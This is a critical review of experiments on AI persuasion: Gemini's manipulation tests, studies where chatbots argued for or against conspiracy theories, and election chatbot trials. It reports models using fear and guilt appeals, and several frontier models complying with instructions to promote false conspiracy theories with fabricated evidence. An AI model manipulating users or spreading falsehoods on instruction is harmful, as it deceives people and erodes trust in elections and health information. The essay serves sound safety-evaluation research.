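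In finance, 52 per cent of the people who read the cards staked their extra bonus, compared with 60 and 62 per cent in the two groups that talked to Gemini. Participants staked it on their own final split, whichever fund that favoured, so someone who rejected Gemini's advice and backed her own judgement would also count. This measure seems to reflect confidence in a decision more than obedience to the model. In health, neither measure of behaviour showed a significant difference.

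### When the control group is also persuaded

The cards were persuasive material themselves. Policy participants had to read six arguments, all on the same side. In finance and health, three cards praised one option and three criticised the other. The odds ratios therefore measure how much more persuasive Gemini was than a page of one-sided text, so they understate its total effect.

On health, Gemini with manipulative instructions flipped 55 per cent of opponents, but the odds ratio was only 1.42 because the health cards had flipped 46 per cent. If the health cards had been as weak as the policy cards, the same result for Gemini would have given an odds ratio of about 2.7.

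The study's highest odds ratio, 4.76 for strengthening beliefs in finance, is high because the finance cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17 per cent of eligible participants. Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 49 per cent in finance, which is lower than its 56 per cent in policy and 59 per cent in health. If the finance cards had done as well as the policy cards, the ratio would have been about 1.1. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation was most effective in finance, and Gemini's flip rate, which was also highest in finance, supports this. The strengthening results support it only if the finance task was unusually difficult for any persuader. It may have been, because many people dislike putting most of their money into one fund.

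Akbulut and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the health cards more appealing because the team presented them as reviews from focus groups, whereas it presented the policy cards as summaries of search results. In the goal-only condition, participants also rated Gemini's knowledge of the subject at 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive in health. The team thinks Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it follow its instructions more rigidly.

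Comparing a chatbot with one-sided text is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, because propagandists can already write leaflets and the company needs to know what the model would add. But a ratio near 1 only shows that Gemini was about as persuasive as the cards, which may have been very persuasive. A fourth group that read something irrelevant would have shown how persuasive the cards were, and how many people "flip" between two imaginary supplements just because they had no settled preference.

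### More manipulation, similar results

The team used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and turning people against an out-group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's responses in the manipulative condition and in 8.8 per cent in the goal-only condition. These rates are approximate, because the judging model agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57 per cent of a set of mostly borderline cases.

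More than three times as many responses contained cues in the manipulative condition, but the share of policy opponents who flipped was 49 per cent against 46, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ordinary argument seems to account for most of the flips in this group. Manipulative instructions made more difference in health, where they raised the share who flipped from 41 to 55 per cent. But Akbulut and colleagues didn't count cues in health conversations, so the increase could be due to another difference in the instructions, such as the ban on deception in the goal-only condition.

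The team also checked which cues correlated with changes of belief. Participants were less likely to come to agree with Gemini in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Appeals to fear and guilt may not work very well. But Gemini might also have used them when a participant was already resisting. In that case, the participant's strong opposition would explain both the appeals and the failure to persuade.

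The team varied participants' resistance directly in a separate set of simulated conversations. A language model played the participant and was sometimes told to accept Gemini's suggestions and sometimes told to challenge them. Cue rates were much higher in these simulations, at 64.5 per cent in the manipulative condition and 22.3 per cent in the goal-only condition. The simulations can show how a model treats an opponent, but not whether a real opponent would change her mind.

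### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues compared the countries on four outcomes in each subject: flips, strengthening and the two tests of behaviour. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the US and the UK differed in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to take the actions offered in policy and health, even though fewer strengthened their beliefs. Flip rates varied less between countries, and in policy the Indian and British rates did not differ significantly.

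Akbulut and colleagues take this as a reason to test models in the places where people will use them. That seems right, but the comparisons don't show whether Gemini is more or less persuasive in India. The comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, so Indian participants might have been readier to sign a petition regardless of what they read. The policies and funds were also different in India. It would be better to compare the odds ratios in each country, ideally for a policy question that makes sense in all of them.

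### What later Gemini safety reports kept

Google DeepMind used a smaller version of this test before the full study came out. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, and 189 read flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures but was not significantly more persuasive than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the results were not close to its alert threshold, the level at which it would investigate whether a model had become dangerously manipulative. It did not publish the threshold.

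By February 2026, Google DeepMind had reduced its public result to one number. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the threshold. The card doesn't state how many people took part, which subject produced the maximum, or whether the figure refers to flips or strengthening. The full study doesn't resolve that last question, because its highest ratios for Gemini 3 Pro were 3.44 for flips and 4.76 for strengthening, and neither matches 3.6.

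Google DeepMind ran no new manipulation test for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, relies on the assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro because the company judged that the new model had no meaningful new abilities relevant to severe risks. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), published in August, reports that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached any of the company's capability thresholds.

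Reporting only the maximum loses the main benefit of sorting participants by starting view. If the 3.6 came from strengthening, it describes people who were neutral or already agreed with the model, and a later model could become much better at converting opponents without changing the published figure. The ratio also depends on the cards, so the same model would score lower and look further from the threshold if the cards were more persuasive.

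## Conspiracy experiments: recruiting believers and recruiting the unsure

Google DeepMind sorted its participants by starting view after the conversations were over, but researchers who study conspiracy theories have used starting view to decide who takes part. In 2024, a team of three admitted only people who believed a conspiracy theory, and in 2026 the same three and six colleagues admitted only people who were unsure about one. The two studies otherwise used much the same method. Participants described the theory in their own words, rated it from 0 to 100, talked to a model and rated it again. Comparing the results gives some idea of how much the recruitment rule matters.

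### Believers who chose their own theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether earlier attempts to change conspiracy believers' minds had failed because the arguments were too general to answer the particular evidence each person had in mind. A popular competing explanation is that conspiracy theories meet psychological needs, such as a need for certainty or control. If so, believers want to believe, so evidence shouldn't change their minds.

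The researchers recruited Americans through the online panel CloudResearch Connect and asked them to describe a conspiracy theory they found believable and what had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, summarised each description in one sentence, and participants rated how confident they were that the sentence was true. They excluded people who named no genuine conspiracy theory, rated their theory below 50, or thought the model had summarised it wrongly.

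In the first experiment, 72 per cent of 1,055 people passed this screen. Participants had already rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, which may have brought some to mind, so the team dropped that list from the second experiment. In that experiment, 65 per cent of 2,286 people passed.

The recruitment rule admitted two-thirds of an ordinary panel, so it didn't select a fringe. It counted people as believers whether they rated their theory at 60 or 100. But they all disagreed with the model, which argued that their theory was false, so the study does test persuasion on opponents.

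A computer assigned 60 per cent of the believers to a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their theory, reasons and rating and argued against the theory. The rest, the control group, chatted with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes.

Among people who argued with the model, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief in the control groups fell by only 1 per cent of its starting level in the first experiment and 3 per cent in the second. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of the people who argued with the model went from belief to disbelief, ending up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

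### How far the firmest believers moved

Costello and colleagues looked at several signs that someone held a belief firmly, beginning with the person's starting rating. The effect followed a U-shaped curve across these ratings, so it did not steadily grow or shrink as people became more certain. Topic made little difference. People who believed there was fraud in the 2020 presidential election moved by 10.6 points, and those who believed in a conspiracy about COVID-19 moved by 11.8.

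The theory's importance to participants mattered more. Before the conversation, they rated how important it was to their personal beliefs or understanding of the world, and the higher the rating, the less they moved. Among people who gave the highest possible rating, the effect was 5.8 points, less than half the average in either experiment. The margin of error ran from 0.3 to 11.4 points, so the true effect could be negligible or close to the average.

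Few persuasion studies measure how strongly people hold a view separately from which side they take. In this study, the two measures of strength, certainty and importance, gave different results. A person who is certain that more than one gunman shot President Kennedy may still be easy to persuade if she doesn't care much about it. An evaluator who recorded only certainty would miss most of the resistance. Even the participants who rated their belief as most important may not represent the most committed believers, since everyone in the study was a paid survey participant. Costello and colleagues left open whether a model could persuade people who take part in conspiracy groups or events.

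Other teams have since used the same recruitment rule to study beliefs closer to people's identities. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, applied it to beliefs with deep religious and ethnic ties. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud, and found that belief fell most among those who believed the claims most strongly. This is encouraging, though it may be partly due to regression to the mean and to their beliefs having further to fall.

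### A correction to the sample

In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the 2024 paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had found that they applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the estimated reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent.

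The effects of 16.8 and 12.3 points date from before the correction, so the exact values may have changed slightly. The error affected how participants were classified as believers, but the main result held after 7 per cent of the sample was lost. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

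### Admitting only the unsure

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as it could talk them out of them. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans recruited through Cint, a marketplace for survey participants.

Each participant had to get through two checks:

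1. They named a conspiracy theory they were genuinely unsure about, and wrote down why they partly believed it and partly doubted it. A language model classified the account as real ambivalence, firm belief or rejection, or an invalid answer. People who failed got feedback and one more try.
2. They rated a one-sentence version of the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The team kept only people whose ratings were strictly between 25 and 75.

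A rating of 50 can come from someone who is torn or from someone who can't be bothered to think about it, and the written account helps tell them apart. The extra try is a weakness because a convinced believer could learn from the feedback what to write. But she would still have to give a middling rating, and the team's main estimates hardly changed under different screening thresholds.

A computer then randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and sent it four or five messages on average. Those who had heard the case for a theory later had a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

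### The case for starting in the middle

Suppose a model talked believers out of a theory and sceptics into it, and the believers moved 16 points while the sceptics moved 8. The model might argue better when the truth is on its side, or the sceptics might be harder to persuade of anything, since believers and sceptics differ psychologically in many ways. Costello and colleagues recruited unsure people to rule out the second explanation. Random assignment within a single group makes the people who hear the case for a theory similar to those who hear the case against it.

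Unsure people can also move in either direction, so the ends of the belief scale distort the comparison less. In practice, someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory has good reason to start with people who already half-believe it, and a study that recruits unsure people measures the danger to them directly.

These are good reasons to leave sceptics out when comparing a model's power to mislead with its power to inform. They don't apply to a safety test that measures only how far a model can mislead people, because that test needs a control group but doesn't need the model to argue both sides.

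### Arguing for and against

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost virtually all its safeguards through extra training. Participants' belief in the theory started at 55 on average. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories across the four experiments as false and 2 per cent as true.

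The averages don't show that large shifts away from the theory were more common than large shifts towards it. Sixteen per cent of participants moved 40 points or more away from the theory, compared with 7 per cent who moved that far towards it. Costello and colleagues interpret this as many people deciding that a theory might have some merit, while a smaller number gave up their theory more completely. They suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind.

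The scale may account for part of this gap. To rise by 40 points, a participant had to start at 60 or below, and to fall by 40 she had to start at 40 or above. Participants started at 55 on average, so more of them probably had room for the large fall than for the large rise. But many must have started near 50, with room for either, so the scale is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Relative to the room available, the misleading model had the larger average effect, at 30 per cent of the possible rise (13.6 out of 45 points), compared with 22 per cent of the possible fall (12.1 out of 55).

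The debunking results also allow a rough comparison of the two recruitment rules. Unsure people lost 22 per cent of their starting belief in the first 2026 experiment, while believers lost 21 and 19 per cent in the two 2024 experiments. The results are also close in points. Costello and colleagues had repeated the 2024 experiment with believers from Lucid, a marketplace that is now part of Cint, and found an effect of 11 points. The models and conversations differed, so the similarity may be partly luck. Still, these results don't suggest that recruiting moderate opponents instead of neutral people would have produced a much smaller effect, at least where the facts supported the model's argument.

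### Safeguards and newer models

The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference: the model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to. In the third experiment, the team told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds when the model argued for the theory, but belief fell about as much as before when it argued against it.

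Part of the reduction came from the about 15 per cent of conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory at all. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for it, it often misled people with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

In the fourth experiment, the team used four of the most advanced models available at the time and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief for the models that mostly followed their instructions.

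| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, truthful arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When told to promote a theory, the fourth model, GPT-5.2, argued against it in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused outright in 15.6 per cent. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models complied at least 88 per cent of the time. Fact-checking rated 41 per cent of Claude's claims supporting the theories as false, 82 per cent of Grok's and 89 per cent of Gemini's.

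The newer models had larger effects than GPT-4o, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation as the ordinary GPT-4o and talked to a different set of recruits, so the models themselves may not explain the whole difference. As the GPT-5.2 result illustrates, a low persuasion score can mean either that a model is unpersuasive or that it refused to try. Only a lack of persuasive ability would hold back someone who can get around the refusals. Costello and colleagues therefore counted attempts to persuade separately from changes in belief.

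They also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it, though nobody actually posted anything. The share of people who would publish a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Arguing for a theory had much less effect. The share rose by about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, just short of statistical significance in both cases, and did not change significantly with Gemini. So people who had become more inclined to believe a theory were often still unwilling to say so in public. They had started out unsure, and some may have wanted more than one conversation before endorsing the theory publicly. People who already leaned towards a theory might have been more willing to post.

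### No group without persuasion

None of the four experiments had a control group that got no persuasion. Costello and colleagues defend this by pointing out that in earlier experiments, people who talked to a model about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. They cite the 2024 study and a later one by the same three researchers, *Just the facts* (2025), which varied features of the debunking conversations to find out why they worked.

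The defence is reasonable with regard to drift. The earlier participants were believers, selected for ratings in the upper half of the scale, so regression to the mean should have lowered their second ratings. If even they lost only 1 to 3 per cent of their starting belief, people selected for middling answers should drift very little.

However, even a small drift would matter for one of the study's conclusions. Suppose that unsure people who hear no arguments lower their ratings by 2 points the second time, perhaps because writing about their doubts has made them more sceptical. This drift would have masked part of the effect of the model that argued for the theory, so its true effect would be 15.6 points instead of 13.6. It would also have inflated the effect of the model that argued against the theory, which would really be 10.1 points instead of 12.1. The gap between the two would grow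 from 1.5 points to 5.5. A drift of 2 points in the other direction would put the debunking model ahead by 2.5.

The finding that GPT-4o can move unsure people toward or away from conspiracy beliefs would easily hold even if their beliefs had drifted in either direction without persuasion. The finding that it does both about equally well is less secure. A control group of a few hundred participants chatting about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, would have settled whether the two effects are similar in size.

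### Who moved most

The drift doesn't affect the difference between the two groups, because it cancels out. Costello and colleagues used this difference to find out who was easiest to persuade. They pooled the conversations in which the models had complied and estimated how much each kind of participant's belief would differ depending on which model they talked to. This difference, which they call the swing, ranged from 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants to 39.1 in the most persuadable.

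Trust in AI was among the strongest predictors of the swing. People whose trust was one standard deviation above average had a swing about 5 points larger. The swing was about 4 points smaller for frequent users of AI and slightly smaller for more educated people. It also varied by theory, at 39 points for the idea that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and 18 for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base associated with alien legends. Political identity, conservatism, religion, race and age did not reliably predict the swing.

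Trust in AI also predicted larger effects among the believers in 2024, as did trust in institutions. The link with trust in AI is more credible because it appeared under both recruitment rules. Evaluators usually try to balance a panel by politics and demographics, but these results suggest that they should also check how much its members trust AI and how often they use it. A convenience sample of people who trust AI but have rarely used it could make a model look considerably more persuasive than a sample of wary regular users would.

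The finding that party made no difference deserves more caution, because the screen removed the people for whom politics would matter most. A Republican who was certain that the 2020 election was stolen could not discuss that theory, nor could a Democrat who was certain that it wasn't. The Republicans and Democrats who remained each discussed a theory that their politics hadn't led them to firmly accept or reject, so the result isn't surprising. Party might make a large difference among people with firm views.

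### The firm sceptic

In these two studies, models talked believers out of false theories and talked unsure people both into and out of them. Neither study shows whether a model can convince someone of a false theory they firmly reject, a case the two studies barely test. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this gap and list creating doubt among sceptics as a next step.

Firm views seemed to be no great obstacle in the 2024 study, but its believers were hearing accurate arguments against theories that were mostly false. The results therefore may not show that a sceptic would move about as far as an unsure person, because a sceptic has the better evidence on her side. She may know enough of it to spot an invented document, or she may have dismissed the theory in a few seconds and know nothing about it.

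The closest thing to a direct test happened by accident in the 2024 data. About 1 per cent of participants in the second experiment named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, so GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to talk them out of a true belief. Their belief rose by 6.5 points compared with the control group, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. They clearly responded differently from people who named false theories, but there were too few of them to tell whether a determined effort to deceive them would have failed. GPT-4 Turbo may also have avoided denying documented history.

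Even if sceptics moved as far as unsure people, few would become believers. A sceptic who started at 5 and rose by 23 points, the average for Claude Opus 4.6, would end at 28, still close to "probably false". A count of conversions would not include her, but she would be much less sure that the conspiracy theory was false. That might be enough for someone trying to weaken confidence in a vaccine or an election result.

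## Election experiments: chatbots arguing with the other side's voters

Conspiracy believers disagree with the model about what happened, but voters who oppose the candidate it argues for may also have a party to defend. Many people think of themselves as Democrats or Republicans much as others think of themselves as Catholics. Theories of politically motivated reasoning predict that this *party identity* will make them discount facts that favour the other side. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested that prediction during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

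### How the conversations worked

In August and September 2024, the team recruited 2,306 Americans through Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also said how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose if the election were that day. Then they picked the policy issue (or, in half the cases, the personal quality) that mattered most to them in a candidate and explained why in writing.

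Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to support Harris or Trump. The chatbot could search the internet, had the participant's answers, and was instructed to be respectful and stick to facts. It was also instructed to encourage people who already favoured its candidate to vote and to discourage the others from voting.

Lin and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot to support Harris or Trump, so about half the participants leaned towards the other candidate. The researchers counted everyone as a supporter of the candidate they leaned towards, which gave 1,259 Harris supporters and 1,047 Trump supporters, so there was no undecided group. However, 369 participants called themselves independents.

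The 1,530 Canadians talked about the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, and the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. The 2,118 Poles talked about the presidential candidates Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. Everyone in both countries discussed a policy issue, and the chatbots no longer tried to keep opponents from voting.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The team told them that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. They learned about the AI's real instructions in the debriefing. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but the study's own description of its procedure is better evidence.

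### Ratings and votes

In conversations about policy, the chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Cornell University). Conversations about personality were about half as persuasive. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

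A shift of 3.9 points may not mean much if someone moves from 100 to 96. The question about whom people would vote for is a better guide to whether anyone changed sides. The table shows the gap between people who talked to one chatbot and people who talked to the opposing one, averaged over all participants. Ratings are in points on the 100-point scale and votes are in percentage points.

| Election | Candidate rating | Vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski | Vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki |
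|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Poland | 9.9 | 9.5 | 6.3 |

Each figure combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so a single chatbot had roughly half the effect. In Canada, for example, ratings moved 4.6 points towards Carney after a conversation with the pro-Carney chatbot and 5.2 points towards Poilievre after one with the pro-Poilievre chatbot. If opponents moved by about 10 points, supporters can hardly have moved at all.

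Stated votes changed about as much as ratings did, so the chatbots did more than slightly weaken firm supporters' preferences. Among Canadians and Poles who had not initially backed the chatbot's candidate, the team estimated a change in stated vote of about 10 percentage points.

In the United States, the change in stated vote did not differ significantly between Harris and Trump supporters. Lin and colleagues think the chatbots influenced opponents by changing their preferences and supporters by getting them to turn out. Each chatbot made its candidate's supporters about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote. The attempt to discourage opponents from voting had no measurable effect.

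### Arguing without facts

Some of the Canadians and Poles talked to chatbots that were not allowed to use facts, evidence or reasoned argument. These chatbots used metaphors instead, and one compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water, then to a gardener. Under this restriction, the gap in candidate ratings between people who talked to opposing chatbots was 4.2 points instead of 10.0 in Canada, and 2.2 instead of 9.9 in Poland. Stopping the chatbots from tailoring their arguments to the participant, which the team tried only in Poland, made no significant difference.

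Lin and colleagues see this as evidence against motivated reasoning, because opponents responded to facts that favoured the other side. It does count against the strong claim that partisans ignore such facts. But the restricted chatbots also answered fewer objections in advance and did less to make people think the question through, so the missing facts may not account for the whole drop. Some of the claims the chatbots presented as facts were also false, and in all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims.

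### Opponents compared with supporters

In their commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the chatbots were better at persuading opponents than at mobilising supporters. This is partly a ceiling effect, since most supporters started at or very near their end of the scale.

Regression to the mean also exaggerates the difference between opponents and supporters. People who first give extreme ratings tend to give more moderate ones later, which looks like persuasion among opponents and failed persuasion among supporters. The separate figures for the two sides don't correct for this, because they compare people's ratings before and after the conversation, and the election experiments had no control group without political persuasion.

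The Polish conversations without facts give a rough idea of the size of this drift. After talking to the chatbot that supported Nawrocki, his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski. The average shift among everyone who talked to it was 0.4 points towards Nawrocki, so Trzaskowski's supporters must have moved about 3.3 points towards Nawrocki. Both camps moved about the same distance towards the middle, which is what regression to the mean would produce if the chatbot had persuaded nobody. Lin and colleagues instead conclude that the chatbot put Nawrocki's supporters off.

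If the drift was as large in the other Polish conversations, it accounts for about 3 of the 10 points by which opponents moved, and the real effect on them was nearer 7. The effect on supporters would be about 3 points larger than it appeared. American ratings were more stable, so the drift there was probably smaller, but the effect was smaller too.

Comparing the two chatbots within one camp cancels out the drift but doesn't separate the chatbots' effects. Among Trump supporters, the gap between the chatbots is how far the Harris chatbot moved them toward Harris plus how far the Trump chatbot moved them toward Trump. A third group that talked about something else would have made it possible to measure each effect separately.

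### A ballot measure on psychedelics

The team did include such a group in a smaller experiment in Massachusetts, in the week before the November 2024 election, when the state voted on whether to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, and the team used these ratings to divide them into three groups. People with strong views talked either to a chatbot that argued against their position or to one that argued that cats are better than dogs. Those in between heard the case for or against legalisation.

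| Starting support | Participants | Comparison | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 99 | Case for legalisation, against cats | +14.8 |
| 20 to 80 | 193 | Case for, against case against | +22.7 |
| Above 80 | 209 | Case against legalisation, against cats | −5.6 |

No one with a strong view heard an argument for it, so both outer groups consisted of opponents, and ceiling effects didn't limit how far either could move. Their control groups had passed the same screen, so the comparison accounts for regression to the mean. These two groups give the study's cleanest estimates of how far opponents move.

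These estimates are also imprecise. The 14.8-point effect comes from 99 people, and the margin of error puts it between 6 and 24 points. The difference between 14.8 and 5.6 was not statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests it ran, and the team dropped a passage speculating about what the difference meant.

The middle group is the study's closest equivalent to a sample of undecided voters. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved this group by about 11 points. The average shift for the two groups of opponents, weighted by size, is between 8 and 9 points. On this issue, a sample of undecided people would have overstated the effect on strong opponents, but only by a few points. It would also have hidden the possibility that one side was much easier to move than the other.

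### Party identity or familiar candidates?

The strong opponents of legalisation were also Americans, yet they moved almost four times as far as likely Trump voters did. The difference therefore came from something about the presidential race, and not simply from Americans being harder to persuade than Canadians or Poles. Room to move can't explain it, because opposing voters in every experiment could still move across most of the scale.

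Party identity may explain the difference. A Republican can change her mind about psychedelics without feeling disloyal, but she may feel disloyal if she supports Harris. The participants' feelings about the parties fit this explanation. In the United States, feelings towards Democrats and Republicans did not differ measurably between people who had talked to different chatbots. In Canada, warmth towards the Liberals differed by 2.2 points and warmth towards the Conservatives by 3.9, and in Poland warmth towards each candidate's voters differed by about 5 points.

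This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the American chatbots had much less effect on candidate ratings. A proportionate change in feelings would have been only about 1 point, which the experiment could easily have missed.

Lin and colleagues put more weight on familiarity. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and somewhat less about Harris, but probably few had heard as much about the psychedelics measure. The difference between the candidates could also help explain why Trump voters moved further than Harris voters, since a chatbot was more likely to tell people something new about Harris than about Trump.

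The two explanations are hard to separate because the most loyal partisans also tend to follow politics closely. Lin and colleagues found that people more involved in politics still moved, but less than others did. This could be because they were more attached to their party or because they already knew the arguments. The American participants had rated how important their political beliefs were to their identity. A more direct test would compare people who gave different ratings but knew the same amount about the candidates.

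The American race also had only two serious candidates, whereas Canadians and Poles had more parties to choose from and may have been less settled on one. The American chatbots may also have confused voters by praising a candidate to people who opposed that candidate while telling them not to bother voting. The team removed the instruction to discourage voting before the Canadian experiment, so the country and the instructions changed at the same time. Running the revised version in another American election would show how much the instruction mattered.

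The results so far show that people will move towards the other party's candidate when they hear reasons to, but not how much of the Americans' resistance came from party identity.

### What the referees questioned

In the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee pointed out that people who join survey panels and agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than most voters. The researchers accepted this and added a warning that such people may show larger effects.

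Another referee asked about people who dropped out partway. In the United States, 2,457 people finished the opening questions and 2,306 finished the study. The software did not save incomplete conversations, so the team couldn't see when the others left. However, among people who finished, the groups that talked to the two chatbots had similar starting preferences. If many people had quit after finding that the chatbot opposed their candidate, the Harris chatbot's group would have had too few Trump supporters and the Trump chatbot's group too few Harris supporters. The people who never signed up are therefore a bigger worry than those who dropped out.

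Vargiu and Nai, who were also among the referees, objected to the rating scale. Because it rates the candidates against each other, a rating of 50 could come from someone who likes both, dislikes both or doesn't care. They wondered whether forcing the comparison had inflated the effects. The team replied that participants' stated votes, which could include third parties or abstention, had changed by a similar amount.

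The referees also asked why participants discussed the issue they cared about most. The team had expected this to produce the largest effects, but conceded that it might have done the opposite, since people may already have heard most of the arguments on that issue. The choice made for a demanding test of persuasion on opponents, because it ruled out easy gains on questions that participants had never thought about.

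Lin and colleagues expect that a real campaign would find it very hard to get the other side's supporters to start a conversation with a chatbot, even though those voters' ratings changed most in the experiments.

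## UK AI Security Institute experiments: survey panels assigned a claim at random

An election chatbot argues for one of a few candidates, and most voters already have an opinion of them. There are far more policy questions, and most people have thought hard about only a few. The UK AI Security Institute and its university partners have tested models on hundreds of these questions. They usually recruit panel members without selecting them by their views and assign each one a claim at random, so a participant may support the claim, oppose it or never have considered it.

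### Drawing the claim first

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with British adults recruited through Prolific. Each participant received one of 707 political stances at random, for example that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported the policy, and how much they agreed that it was a bad idea and that it would have good consequences. Their prior view was the average of the three ratings, with the second reversed.

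Most participants then talked to one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. The models had instructions to win support for the stance, and to get people who already supported it to agree "EVEN MORE". The control group chatted about a nonpolitical topic, such as cats or the merits of iPhones. Afterwards everyone answered the same three questions again.

Because participants were assigned claims at random, the opponents in these data aren't one type of person. A Labour voter might oppose cutting immigration but support lifting the two-child limit on benefits, and could get either claim. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, anything unusual about believers could affect the result. However, 49 per cent of the stances in the larger set leaned towards Labour and 31 per cent towards the Conservatives, so Conservative voters were probably opponents more often.

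The drawback of assigning claims at random is that participants often have no stake in the claim they get. One stance was that Britain should build houses on low-quality green belt land, such as scrubland and car parks. A participant who rates this at 35 counts as an opponent, but she may have formed her opinion while reading the question. The team also chose its first ten stances partly because they had moderate public support, to avoid ceiling and floor effects. This was sensible for comparing models, but it excluded claims that nearly everyone rejects.

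The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports a sample of nearly 77,000 participants. The exact figure, 76,977, counts people each time they took part. Going by Prolific account numbers, there were 42,357 different people. The sample is still very large, but many participants had already been through at least one round of AI persuasion.

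### Larger effects on opponents

Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 percentage points across the conditions they tested. Among participants who initially disagreed with the stance, the effect was 15.2 points. Anyone who saw only the average would underestimate the effect on this group by more than a third.

Opponents moved most, by 15.2 points, and supporters lowered the overall average to 9.4. If opponents made up 40 per cent of the sample, for example, everyone else moved by only about 5.5 points on average, because 0.4 × 15.2 + 0.6 × 5.5 ≈ 9.4.

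A ceiling effect could produce the whole difference between the two groups, so the difference doesn't show that opponents were more open to argument. If opponents started at 25 on average and everyone else at 75, for example, opponents would have moved 15.2 of the 75 points available to them, or 20 per cent, and the others 5.5 of 25, or 22 per cent. But 15.2 is still the relevant number for someone who wants to know how far a model can shift people who disagree with the claim it argues for.

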